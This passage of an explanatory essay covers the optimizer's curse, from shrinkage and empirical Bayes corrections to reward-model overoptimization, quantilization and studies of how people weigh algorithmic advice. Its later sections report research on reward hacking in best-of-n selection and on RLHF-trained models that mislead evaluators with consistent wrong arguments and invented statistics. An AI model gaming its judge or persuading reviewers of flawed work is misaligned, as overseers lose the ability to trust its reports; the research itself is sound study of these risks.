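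In the first round the threshold is negative, so a rewrite that measured up to 4.8 points worse than the original would still be worth adopting. Most first rewrites help, and 16 questions are weak evidence against one. Hu and Tang added a rule that the measured gain must also be positive. They did so because an early version of their system estimated the prior from its own history, and after its estimate of s collapsed, it adopted changes that measured worse.

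A standard significance test doesn't account for any of this. At the 5% level, the threshold would be a gain of about 13 points in both rounds, which is about right for the later rewrites but far too strict for the first. Adopting anything with a positive measured gain is optimal only if μ is zero.

### When nobody knows the prior

A common solution, called empirical Bayes, is to estimate the prior from the scores themselves. The average score is used as the estimate of the average true value. The variance of the scores is s² + e², so subtracting e² gives an estimate of s².

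Another comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* contains a good test case. There are ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. The first is labelled 50, with no error. The other nine labels have errors, each generated by rolling two 20-sided dice and subtracting one from the other. Those labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Someone who trusts the labels will take the box marked 60.

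The nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves only 5 for real differences between the boxes, so the reliability is about 0.07. The label of 60 shrinks to 49.4, just below the 50 coins known to be in the certain box. All nine noisy boxes contained 45 coins, so the certain box is the right choice. Empirical Bayes leads to that choice, although its estimate for the box marked 60 is still more than 4 coins too high.

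Estimates of s² are rough when there are few candidates. With 16 plans like the ones in the main example, where the correct s² is 100, the estimate would typically be off by about 73. For a score 25 above the average, the discount could easily be anywhere from 9 to 20. About 6% of the time, the scores would vary so little that the estimate of s² would be zero, and a reviewer using it would conclude that all 16 plans were equally good.

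Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, applied empirical Bayes to Ash, a mental health support chatbot. In each of eight rounds, AI agents rewrote the chatbot's instructions. Its developer, Slingshot AI, tested up to three new versions on real users for about 48 hours and adopted the one that most increased the share of users who returned the next day. Seven rounds produced a winner, and the winners' measured gains compound to 29.4%. Shrinking each gain towards the average for all the versions cuts the total to 13.2%, so the right discount was more than half. The company's product analytics separately showed a 13.7% rise over the same period. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the app was also changing in other ways and the analytics had no control group.

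Empirical Bayes can also work without assuming that true values follow a bell curve. Lu and Deng point to Tweedie's formula, which Bradley Efron applied to selection in 2011. It needs only normally distributed errors and a smooth curve of how common each score is. The best estimate is the score plus e² times the slope of the logarithm of that curve. For the 16 plans, the slope of the logarithm at a score of 125 is −25/200, so the discount is 100 × 0.125 = 12.5, as before. If high scores are more common than they would be under a bell curve, the slope is gentler and the discount is smaller.

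#### Methods that don't use a prior

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's *Inference on Winners* (2024), as Berman and colleagues describe it, corrects the winning plan's score using the fact that it won instead of a prior. If plan 7 won, its score must have been higher than the runner-up's. The method finds the true value that would make the observed score typical among scores higher than the runner-up's. The correction therefore depends on how close the runner-up came, which does not affect the shrinkage formula.

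For a winning score of 125 and errors with a standard deviation of 10, the method gives these estimates.

| Runner-up's score | Estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 105 | 124.7 |
| 120 | 114.3 |
| 124 | about 57 |

The discount is almost zero for a clear win but absurdly large for a near-tie. Andrews and colleagues therefore also proposed a hybrid method, which first calculates a wide range that almost certainly contains the true value, then keeps the estimate within that range. With two candidates, this would keep the last estimate from falling below about 95. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the hybrid was more stable than resampling methods, but its confidence intervals were wider than necessary.

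The bootstrap is a resampling method that simulates the selection. An analyst generates many artificial data sets from the estimates, picks the winner in each, and measures how much the winners are overstated. Gelman and his colleagues tried one version, alongside a Bayesian method, in a 2007 paper that he recalls in *The optimizer’s curse*. Berman and colleagues found that some versions overcorrect when candidates are nearly tied, and that the results depend heavily on settings that analysts have little guidance on choosing.

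Some AI systems tune a decision continuously, such as the weights in an investment portfolio, so there is no list of candidates to count. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) derives a formula that estimates the overstatement from the data and the mathematics of the decision rule. The paper tests it on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations. The uncorrected figures made the portfolio look too good, and a standard method that repeatedly holds back a fifth of the data made it look too bad. The formula's estimate was accurate enough to identify the best setting. The formula can't be used when the decision rule is hidden, which would rule out many language models.

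#### Matching the correction to the aim

Berman and colleagues compared these methods in simulated experiments and found that none was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting did well at predicting the winner's value without bias when the treatments were similar. It picks a winner using half the data, estimates that winner's value from the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results. When one treatment was much better than the other, the uncorrected estimate was best, because there was little overstatement to remove and every correction added noise.

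Holding data back makes the choice itself worse. Suppose two treatments differ by 0.2 standard deviations of individual outcomes, and 50 people receive each. The chance of picking the worse treatment is 16% when using all the data and 24% when using half. The uncorrected ranking was best throughout at avoiding bad picks.

They also ran simulations based on experiments from Optimizely, a platform for testing versions of websites, and assumed that 82% of versions had no effect. Cross-fitting was generally best for removing bias, shrinkage for keeping the typical error small, and the uncorrected ranking for choosing a version.

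### Estimating the spread and the noise

A reviewer can estimate e by having the AI score the same plans twice. The difference between two independent scores for one plan has a standard deviation of e × √2, so if repeat scores typically differ by 14, e is about 10. This method captures only errors that change between runs. If both runs use the same energy forecast, an error in the forecast won't affect the difference, and the estimate of e will be too low.

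If a score is an average over test questions or cases, the reviewer can get e² from one run by dividing the variance between questions by the number of questions. Subtracting e² from the variance of the scores across plans gives s². The reviewer should not subtract error that all the plans share, because it doesn't spread the scores apart. Hu and Tang did subtract it when setting the prior for their main study, and so removed too much noise.

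The same study also tested how well an AI system could estimate its own reliability from the records of a single run. The estimates were off by 0.10 on average, with almost no overall tendency to be too high or too low. With 16 test questions, the winners' measured leads were 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinking them by the estimated reliability brought the average error within 0.6 points of zero. But estimates from individual runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21.

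Reviewers can use past recommendations to check the AI's reliability without relying on its own account of its errors. They need the scores of earlier winners, the results those winners achieved, and the average true value of all the candidates. If past winners scored 125 on average and saved 112.5, and the average candidate is worth 100, then the winners beat the average by 12.5 instead of the predicted 25, so the reliability is 0.5. Ordinary good and bad years make this estimate noisier but don't bias it.

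A reviewer who doesn't know the average candidate's value can still estimate reliability from the slope of results against scores. This works even though the records include only winners, because Senn's simulation shows that winners fall on the same line as everything else. But winners' scores are bunched together, so the slope is hard to measure. With 30 past recommendations and perfectly measured true values, a reviewer who knew the average could estimate the reliability to within about 0.05, while one relying on the slope would typically miss by about 0.17.

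### Is the prior arbitrary?

Another reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* was reasonably uneasy about the Bayesian solution because it wasn't obvious which prior to use. These are the right discounts for a score of 125 under nine different priors, with e fixed at 10. The best estimate is in brackets.

| Average true value | s = 5 | s = 10 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 28 (97) | 17.5 (107.5) | 7 (118) |
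| 100 | 20 (105) | 12.5 (112.5) | 5 (120) |
| 110 | 12 (113) | 7.5 (117.5) | 3 (122) |

The discount ranges from 3 to 28, and the reviewer should approve plan 7 in four cases and reject it in five. So two sensible people with different priors could disagree about the plan even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

A reviewer who declines to choose a prior and takes the 125 at face value is in effect assuming that s is infinite, so that before the AI scored it, a plan to save 10,000 was as plausible as one to save 100. That assumption is harder to defend than anything in the table. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, makes the related point that in drug research, a prior that is vague about one drug's effect can still imply a very precise claim about how the effects of all such drugs are distributed. Checking that claim might require knowing the true effects of hundreds or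 even thousands of drugs.

Data can settle some of the disagreement. The average of 16 scores has a standard error of about 3.5, so if the errors are independent and the scores average 100, true averages of 90 and 110 are both unlikely. That leaves the middle row, where the size of the discount depends on s.

Deciding which candidates are comparable is harder. If plan 7 outsources payroll and the other 15 save energy, the average for outsourcing plans may be a better starting point than the average for all 16. Senn raises the same difficulty for drugs, which belong to classes of similar compounds that may resemble other classes. The reviewer has to decide how much weight to give each level of grouping, and a single set of scores provides little evidence for that decision.

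The discount also depends on the shape of the prior. Suppose that 95% of plans are ordinary and average 100, 5% are breakthroughs and average 130, and s is 5 within each group. A score of 125 should then be lowered by about 11, because it probably belongs to an ordinary plan whose score was raised by chance. A score of 140 should be lowered by only about 9, because it almost certainly belongs to a breakthrough. If the prior were a bell curve, the discount would always grow with the score, so a reviewer who assumed that shape could reject the few exceptional plans.

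The reviewer can decide without settling all of this. If the average is 100, e is 10 and true values follow a bell curve, plan 7 is worth more than 115 only if its reliability is above 0.6, which requires s to be above about 12.2. The reviewer then has to judge whether the true savings of such plans vary by more than that, and the results of past plans can help.

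## When the errors are systematic or the search is aimed at the evaluator

The shrinkage formula works when each score is a true value plus an independent, bell-shaped error that averages zero for every kind of plan. A higher score then always means a better plan on average, and the reviewer only has to work out how much better. A constant bias does little damage, because if an AI overstates every plan by 8, the reviewer can see this in past results and subtract 8. Errors do much more harm when they are largest for the plans that a search for high scores selects.

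### A model that is accurate almost everywhere

Many decision systems can't try out their plans. Instead, they fit a model to past data, search for the decision with the best predicted outcome, and report that prediction as the score. This is common where trials are expensive, as with treatment policies learned from patient records. Bastani, Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin found that 35 of the 53 papers that used flawed methods had evaluated a decision with the same model that chose it. The most common defence, in 25 papers, was that the model predicted accurately. Another 19 cited stable results across subsamples, and 7 cited calibration, meaning that predictions matched observed frequencies.

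A concrete version of one of their constructions shows why these defences fail. Suppose a machine's output rises steadily with its load and reaches 100 units an hour at 99% load. Above that it overheats, and output drops to zero at full load. An engineer runs it at random loads and records the output perfectly, and an AI fits a straight line through zero to the results.

The line explains 96% of the variation in output. At half load it predicts 49.8 units, and the actual output is 50.5. But because the line only goes up, the AI recommends full load, where it predicts 99.5 units and the machine produces nothing.

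Held-out test data wouldn't reveal the problem, because only one load in a hundred falls in the region where the line is badly wrong. More data wouldn't help either, since the same line would still fit best. Sample splitting removes errors that differ between two halves of the data, but both halves give the same line and the same prediction of 99.5. Shrinkage also fails, because a reviewer who estimated the reliability from test data would get 0.96 and lower the prediction only to about 98. A single trial at full load would show the error.

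Sudden cliffs like this may be rare, but a model with many inputs has many combinations of them with little data, where it can be wrong. A model with the right shape can also be wrong. In a second constructed example, nearly all past refugees went to city B, and their chance of work depended on a personal characteristic, such as education, and not on the city. With so few people in city A, a standard technique for stabilising estimates splits the credit for education between "educated" and "educated and in B". The model then predicts that less educated people would do better in A, so sending them there appears to produce a gain. Fresh samples produce the same split and the same false gain.

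The false gains of about 60% that Bastani and Bastani reported came from a simulation with 43 locations, 33,000 past refugees and 1,000 new ones to place. Each person's chance of work was half a personal effect and half a location effect. Because these effects were simply added together and every location was full, reassigning people could change who found work but not how many did. Boosted decision trees, the method Kirk Bansak's team had used on real refugee data in 2018, produced the false gains. Two other types of model overstated the gain less here, though they did worse in other versions of the simulation.

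The simulation shows that the method can report gains that don't exist, but it can't show that the 2018 gains were false. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) went back to the real data to check. They used inverse probability weighting, which needs no model of outcomes. It includes only refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to unlikely placements.

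In the original data, 33.7% of refugees found work. The model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points, and weighting gave 14.2, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 28.8. In a newer data set, the model predicted 8.4 points and weighting gave 4.3, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7, while methods that combine the model with observed outcomes gave about 8.5. So the gains are probably real, but their size is very uncertain. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models avoided the curse because they already pull extreme predictions towards the average, though nobody could have confirmed that from the predictions alone.

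Observed outcomes are much less useful for evaluating a rule if the AI has already used them to choose it. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, studied rules that treat the highest-scoring fraction of a population. When the same data were used to learn and evaluate the rule, refitting only the outcome model on separate portions of the data made the estimates more optimistic. Learning the rule itself on separate portions reduced the bias by 58% to 92% across eight simulated settings. But the second method estimates how well such rules perform on average, not how well the particular rule under review performs.

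### Errors with heavy tails

Even errors that average zero for every plan can make the shrinkage formula fail if very large errors are common enough. This can happen when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. A scoring system might have heavy-tailed errors if it occasionally misplaced a decimal point or counted the same saving many times.

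Suppose the errors in the AI's scores for cost-cutting plans still have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, but follow a heavy-tailed curve, the Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Most errors are then smaller than under a bell curve, but about one score in 600 is more than 50 too high, compared with one in 3.5 million. The table shows the best estimate of a plan's true value in each case.

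| Score | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 112.5 | 114.3 |
| 130 | 115.0 | 115.1 |
| 150 | 125.0 | 110.0 |
| 200 | 150.0 | 104.2 |
| 300 | 200.0 | 102.0 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the best estimate of a plan's true savings rises with its score to a peak of about 115 and then falls, because a very high score is more likely to come from a large error than from an excellent plan. The existing reform saves 115, so no score could show that a new plan is enough better to justify replacing it.

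With heavy-tailed errors, more searching can make the choice worse. The best of 16 plans is worth about 112 with either kind of error. The best of 1,000 typically scores about 146 and is worth 123 with normal errors, but scores about 170 and is worth 107 with heavy-tailed ones. With heavy-tailed errors, the best of a million would score over 700 and be worth 100.6, hardly more than a plan picked at random.

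In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if errors are independent of true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, raising the score required for selection eventually brings the average true value back to that of an unselected candidate. They also prove that the average true value keeps rising if the errors have light enough tails and true values have no upper limit.

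Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Scores for text written by a language model roughly followed a bell curve, and a deliberate search for high-scoring strings of text found only modest scores. This is somewhat reassuring, but they measured the scores, not the errors in them. They also think that real errors probably depend on true values, while their result for light tails assumes that errors don't.

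The search method also matters. Training a model to maximise a heavy-tailed score can in theory raise the score without limit while barely changing the model's usual behaviour. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that picking the best of n answers is less dangerous for one class of heavy-tailed scores, because the expected top score then grows only as a power of the logarithm of n. This limits how inflated the winning score can get, but it does not limit the share of that score that is error.

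### Searching against a learned judge

Best-of-n selection returns whichever of n answers a reward model scores highest. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as n grows. Human judgments were too expensive to collect on that scale, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices between pairs of answers, then used the smaller models to select from the n answers.

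The smaller models' scores kept rising with n, but the true reward rose and then fell. It followed the curve

**true gain = d × (α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)**

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The distance d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the generator's usual ones, and it grows slowly with n, from 1.4 at n = 16 to 2.4 at n = 1,000. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

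Independent normal errors can't produce such a downturn, because with errors of that kind a higher score always means a higher expected true value. The paper attributes the downturn mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in training, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the problem.

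The same downturn appears in more recent experiments where true quality means whether an answer is correct. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question. They also tested a penalty for unusual answers. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, and the system lowers an answer's score when that network predicts poorly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

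| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| Hard reasoning | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On two of the three tasks, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model's score worked best. Both the language model and the reward model were small and weak, so the problem may be smaller with stronger systems. But the penalty corrects an error that ordinary shrinkage misses, because it lowers the least reliable scores most.

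Stopping the search earlier can also help. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly general conditions, average true reward has at most one turning point as n, the number of candidate answers, increases. A developer who can obtain true scores for a sample of answers can therefore find the best n. Developers can also pick an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. In a test where the reward model misjudged only the top 5% of answers, this raised the true reward by about 10% over always taking the top-scoring answer, once n reached about 50. If the reward model is always at odds with the truth, it is best not to select among answers at all.

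*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the shortfall from the ideal choice is at least proportional to the reward model's error times the square root of the number of answers sampled. In these cases, quadrupling the number of answers doubles the minimum shortfall. These are worst cases, but they show that low average error doesn't make an unlimited search safe.

How far a search can usefully go depends on how much the judge has learned. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that when a judge is trained on M comparisons between answers, the largest true gain a search can achieve grows only with the square root of log M. If every comparison is relevant to the question, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only about 37%. The square-root curve fitted experiments with reward models of three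 sizes well, although a curve that grows with log M itself fitted nearly as well and sometimes slightly better.

A reviewer who knows how true value varies with score, all the way up to the winner's score, still doesn't need to adjust for the number of candidates. But people mostly check ordinary answers, and few of those score as high as the best of 1,000. A long search therefore suggests that the winner's score is above the range in which anyone has tested the judge.

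### When the reviewer's approval is the target

A reviewer who distrusts the score may read the plan and form an independent opinion. That opinion is a good check only if the AI was not selected or trained to produce plans that reviewers like.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how such training affects people's judgment. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model predicts people will approve of. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Its training reward came either from people's verdicts on similar arguments or from users' general preferences between chatbots. Another model wrote short programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on simple tests.

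In one study, 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers judged whether a model's answers were correct, without knowing which version of the model had written them. They had three minutes to check the answer to a question and ten to check a program, and they earned more for correct judgments. Their approval rate was 6 to 14 percentage points higher for answers the model wrote after training, but those answers were hardly more accurate.

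| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All verdicts mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, people's verdicts | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The evaluators put in at least as much effort with the trained model as with the original. On the questions, they used the full three minutes with both. On the programs, they spent slightly longer with the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes with the trained model, so a few gullible people didn't drive the result. When the researchers trained the models on real correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the approval-based reward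 was the cause, rather than training in general.

The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. Wrong arguments became more consistent and cited invented statistics that looked authoritative. Wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on testing them instead. Some passed every test the evaluators wrote. The models were small by current standards and the time limits were tight, so the exact figures may not apply to a careful reviewer of a modern system.

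A favourable impression is evidence for a plan only to the extent that good plans produce it more often than bad ones. Suppose half of an AI's answers are correct and a reviewer approves 80% of those. If the reviewer also approves 41% of the wrong answers, an approved answer has a 66% chance of being correct. If training raises the approval rate for wrong answers to 65.1%, an approved answer has only a 55% chance of being correct, barely above the 50% before review, though the reviewer may feel just as confident.

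Selection can do the same thing without any training. Suppose an AI generates 16 flawed plans, each with an independent 10% chance of convincing the reviewer. At least one will be convincing about 81% of the time, and an AI that can predict the reviewer's reaction will show a convincing one. A reviewer who approves only 10% of flawed plans picked at random could therefore approve most of those this AI presents.

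### Choosing at random from the top

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how hard the AI searches. The AI picks at random from the top fraction q of plans instead of taking the highest-scoring one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines this as drawing from the top q of a base distribution, ranked by expected value. Here, the base distribution is the range of plans the AI's generator ordinarily produces.

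The method limits expected harm no matter what kind of errors the scores contain. Picking at random from the top 1% makes each plan in that group 100 times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw from all plans, and rules out the rest. In general, picking from the top fraction q can't raise any plan's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, so the expected harm can't exceed 1/q times that of a randomly generated plan. Suppose one plan in 10,000 would do serious damage and exploits a loophole that gives it an enormous score. The top-scoring plan out of a million would almost certainly be one of these, while a quantilizer with q at 1% would pick one at most 1% of the time.

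The drawback of quantilization is that the AI passes over its best plans when the scores are good. In the cost-cutting example with normal errors, a random plan from the top 1% is worth about 119 on average, 4 less than the best of 1,000. With heavy-tailed errors, it is worth about 112, 5 more than the best of 1,000. Quantilization therefore lowers the average result slightly when errors are well behaved and prevents much larger losses when they aren't.

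*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a similar agent that explores every available state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. Its average loss is close to zero when the observed reward is false in only a small share of states.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the practical problems of finding a trustworthy base distribution and setting the level of risk. Lowering q seems to improve results until, perhaps suddenly, it stops helping. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the generator. If training for approval has left 5% of the generator's plans persuasive but harmful, a quantilizer with q at 1% limits the chance of picking one only to 100 × 5%, or 500%, which guarantees nothing.

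## How much weight people give to advice from people and machines

Psychologists usually study advice-taking with the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, called the judge, estimates a number such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and can revise the first answer. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the standard measure of how far the judge moves:

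**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

Suppose a reviewer expects a typical cost-cutting plan to save 100, sees the AI's score of 125 for plan 7, and settles on 110. The weight of advice is 10/25, or 0.4, meaning the reviewer moved 40% of the way to the score. The reviewer also discounted the score by 15. In general, the discount is (1 − weight) × (score − first estimate), so a judge-advisor experiment also measures a discount.

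If the reviewer's first estimate is the value of an average plan, the ideal weight on the score equals the score's reliability, because the shrinkage formula moves the estimate that fraction of the way from the average to the score. For plan 7, that weight is 0.5. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, use an equivalent rule in their model of a person who combines a prior belief with one recommendation. Their weight is r/(1 + r), where r is the variance of the prior divided by the perceived variance of the adviser's error. Someone who misjudges the adviser's error will therefore use the wrong weight even if their arithmetic is correct.

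A reviewer who already knows something about plan 7 should move less toward the AI's score. Suppose the reviewer has independently estimated the plan's savings, with an error as large as the AI's, and combined that with the average of 100 to get a first estimate. The first estimate then has a standard deviation of about 7.1 instead of 10, so the ideal weight on the AI's score falls from a half to a third.

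In the standard experiment, the adviser estimates the same quantity as the judge and doesn't choose which quantity to report. The results therefore show how much people trust advice in general, but not whether they would trust it less if someone had picked it because it was high.

### How far people usually move

Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 results from 129 separate groups totaling 17,296 people. On average, people moved their answers 39% of the way to the advice. How far they moved depended on how the experimenters described the adviser, for example as a novice, another participant or an expert.

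| Described quality of the adviser | Average weight of advice | Weight after adjusting for missing studies |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Neutral | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| High | 0.48 | 0.41 |

All of these figures record what people did with their estimates. The adjustment in the last column is tentative because a test on all the studies together found signs that studies with low weights were missing, but separate tests on the three groups did not.

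People give more weight to advisers who are described as better, but the average weight rose only from 0.32 for the worst-described advisers to 0.48 for the best. The reliability of an AI's scores could vary far more, from near 0 to near 1. Bailey and colleagues conclude that the adviser's description had an independent effect on the weight and that the advice's real accuracy did not. The evidence that accuracy had no independent effect is weak, because they could code accuracy for only 35% of the results and left it out of the analysis that compared predictors. Accuracy did predict the weight when they considered it alone.

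When the description was neutral, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with one definite answer, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones such as stock forecasts. Estimating a plan's future savings is more like forecasting a stock than estimating the distance between two cities, so 0.4 may be too low a guess for how far reviewers move.

Researchers often say that people typically give advice too little weight, a tendency they call egocentric discounting. Their benchmark is a weight of 0.5, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates usually improves on either one. That benchmark doesn't account for a prior, so a reviewer who follows it can still be too optimistic. If the reviewer and the AI independently estimated plan 7's savings at 125, the average would also be 125, but the best estimate for a plan from this family would be 116.7.

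### When people abandon an algorithm

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on distrust of machine advice. In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as a business school admissions officer and forecast how well real students had done. They could also use forecasts from a statistical model built on the same kind of information. Before deciding whether to use the model, some participants saw 15 of its forecasts alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither.

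Every participant then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, which was $1 for each of ten forecasts within 5 percentiles of the truth. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

The same thing happened when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and when they chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's for students and 90% to 97% more for airline passengers. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. They were still less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen its forecasts.

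Seeing the model perform sometimes had a modest effect on whether people chose it. In the largest study, with 1,036 people, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among these participants, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Participants also rated their confidence in the model and in themselves on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People who had seen only their own forecasts, which were worse than the model's, rated their confidence in themselves at 2.47, compared with 2.70 among those who had seen none, but this difference could be due to chance. The drop in confidence in the model explained only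 part of the change in behaviour. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still chose the human.

Reviewers can usually change a recommendation as well as choose between it and their own judgment. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's to earn a bonus. They were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

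### When people prefer an algorithm

Other experiments have found the opposite preference. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave all participants the same advice, changed only the label, and compared the average weight of advice under each label. The advice was an average of many earlier participants' estimates, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm.

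| What participants estimated | Advice labelled as from people | Advice labelled as from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| The chart positions of songs | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How someone would rate a possible date | 0.26 | 0.38 |

These are measures of behaviour, and they surprised specialists. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the dating experiment, they predicted on average that participants would give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's.

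In another experiment, people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the options were an algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, and 66% did when the alternative was their own estimate. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be a preference for one's own judgement.

Seventy US national security professionals changed their forecasts less in response to advice than 301 members of the public did, whether the advice came from people or an algorithm. When it came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were also less accurate than the public's. If this holds more widely, experienced reviewers would apply larger discounts than the averages above suggest, whether or not the score justifies them.

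Logg and colleagues also tested whether people give more weight to advice that deserves it. They told 671 participants either that the advice came from one randomly chosen person or that an algorithm had based it on the estimates of 314 people. The ideal weight is about 0.5 for one person's estimate and close to 1 for the average of 314. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm but fell much further short of the ideal weight for it.

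Individual weights varied widely. In the photograph experiment, the weights on the algorithm's advice had a standard deviation of 0.37, more than if every weight from 0 to 1 had been equally common. Many people must have either nearly ignored the advice or nearly copied it. This variation affects approval decisions. If every reviewer gave plan 7's score a weight of 0.4, they would all value the plan at 110 and reject it in favour of the reform that saves 115. If 40% of reviewers accepted the score outright and the rest ignored it, the average weight would still be 0.4, but those 40% would approve the plan.

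### Reconciling aversion and appreciation

The two sets of experiments contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier studies who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent. Their own participants also got no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy. A reviewer could easily give a new AI system more weight than a colleague, then give it less after seeing one of its recommendations fail.

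*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) pools 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, and proposes that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. When both conditions held, the average effect was d = 0.27 in favour of AI, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Otherwise it was −0.50, against AI. The preference for AI was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour, so a survey in which staff praise an AI system may overstate how much they will rely on it.

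*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle and colleagues, 2025) covers two decades of experiments on consumers, with 440 results from 76,142 people. The average effect was a mild aversion to AI, d = −0.21. The effect was smaller in more realistic studies, and it has moved towards zero in recent years, particularly for one kind of attitude, judgements of an AI's competence. The −0.21 averages many kinds of consumer response, so it doesn't measure how far a reviewer will move towards a score.

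The syntheses disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found that responses to robots were the most negative. Both imply that reactions depend on the setting, so it isn't safe to assume by default that reviewers will show either aversion or appreciation.

For plan 7, the label has a fairly small effect. Increasing the weight from 0.30, as in the photograph experiment, to 0.45 would raise the reviewer's estimate from 107.5 to about 111.3. Both are below the best estimate of 112.5, and both lead to rejection. But the score is equally reliable under either label, so if the label changes the reviewer's estimate, the estimate is wrong under at least one label.

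### One weight for every case

People could give advice a reasonable weight on average and still use it badly if they don't change the weight from case to case. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) calls this naive advice weighting. A person averages their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight whether or not they know something important that the algorithm doesn't.

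Suppose a reviewer always gives an AI's score a weight of 0.5. Plan 7 depends on a contract that the organisation has just lost, which will reduce the plan's savings by 20, and the AI's score of 125 doesn't account for this. The reviewer starts from 80, which is the average plan's 100 minus 20, and moves halfway to 125, reaching 102.5. The right answer is the shrunk score of 112.5 minus the full 20, or 92.5. The reviewer's estimate is 10 too high because averaging counted only half of the loss.

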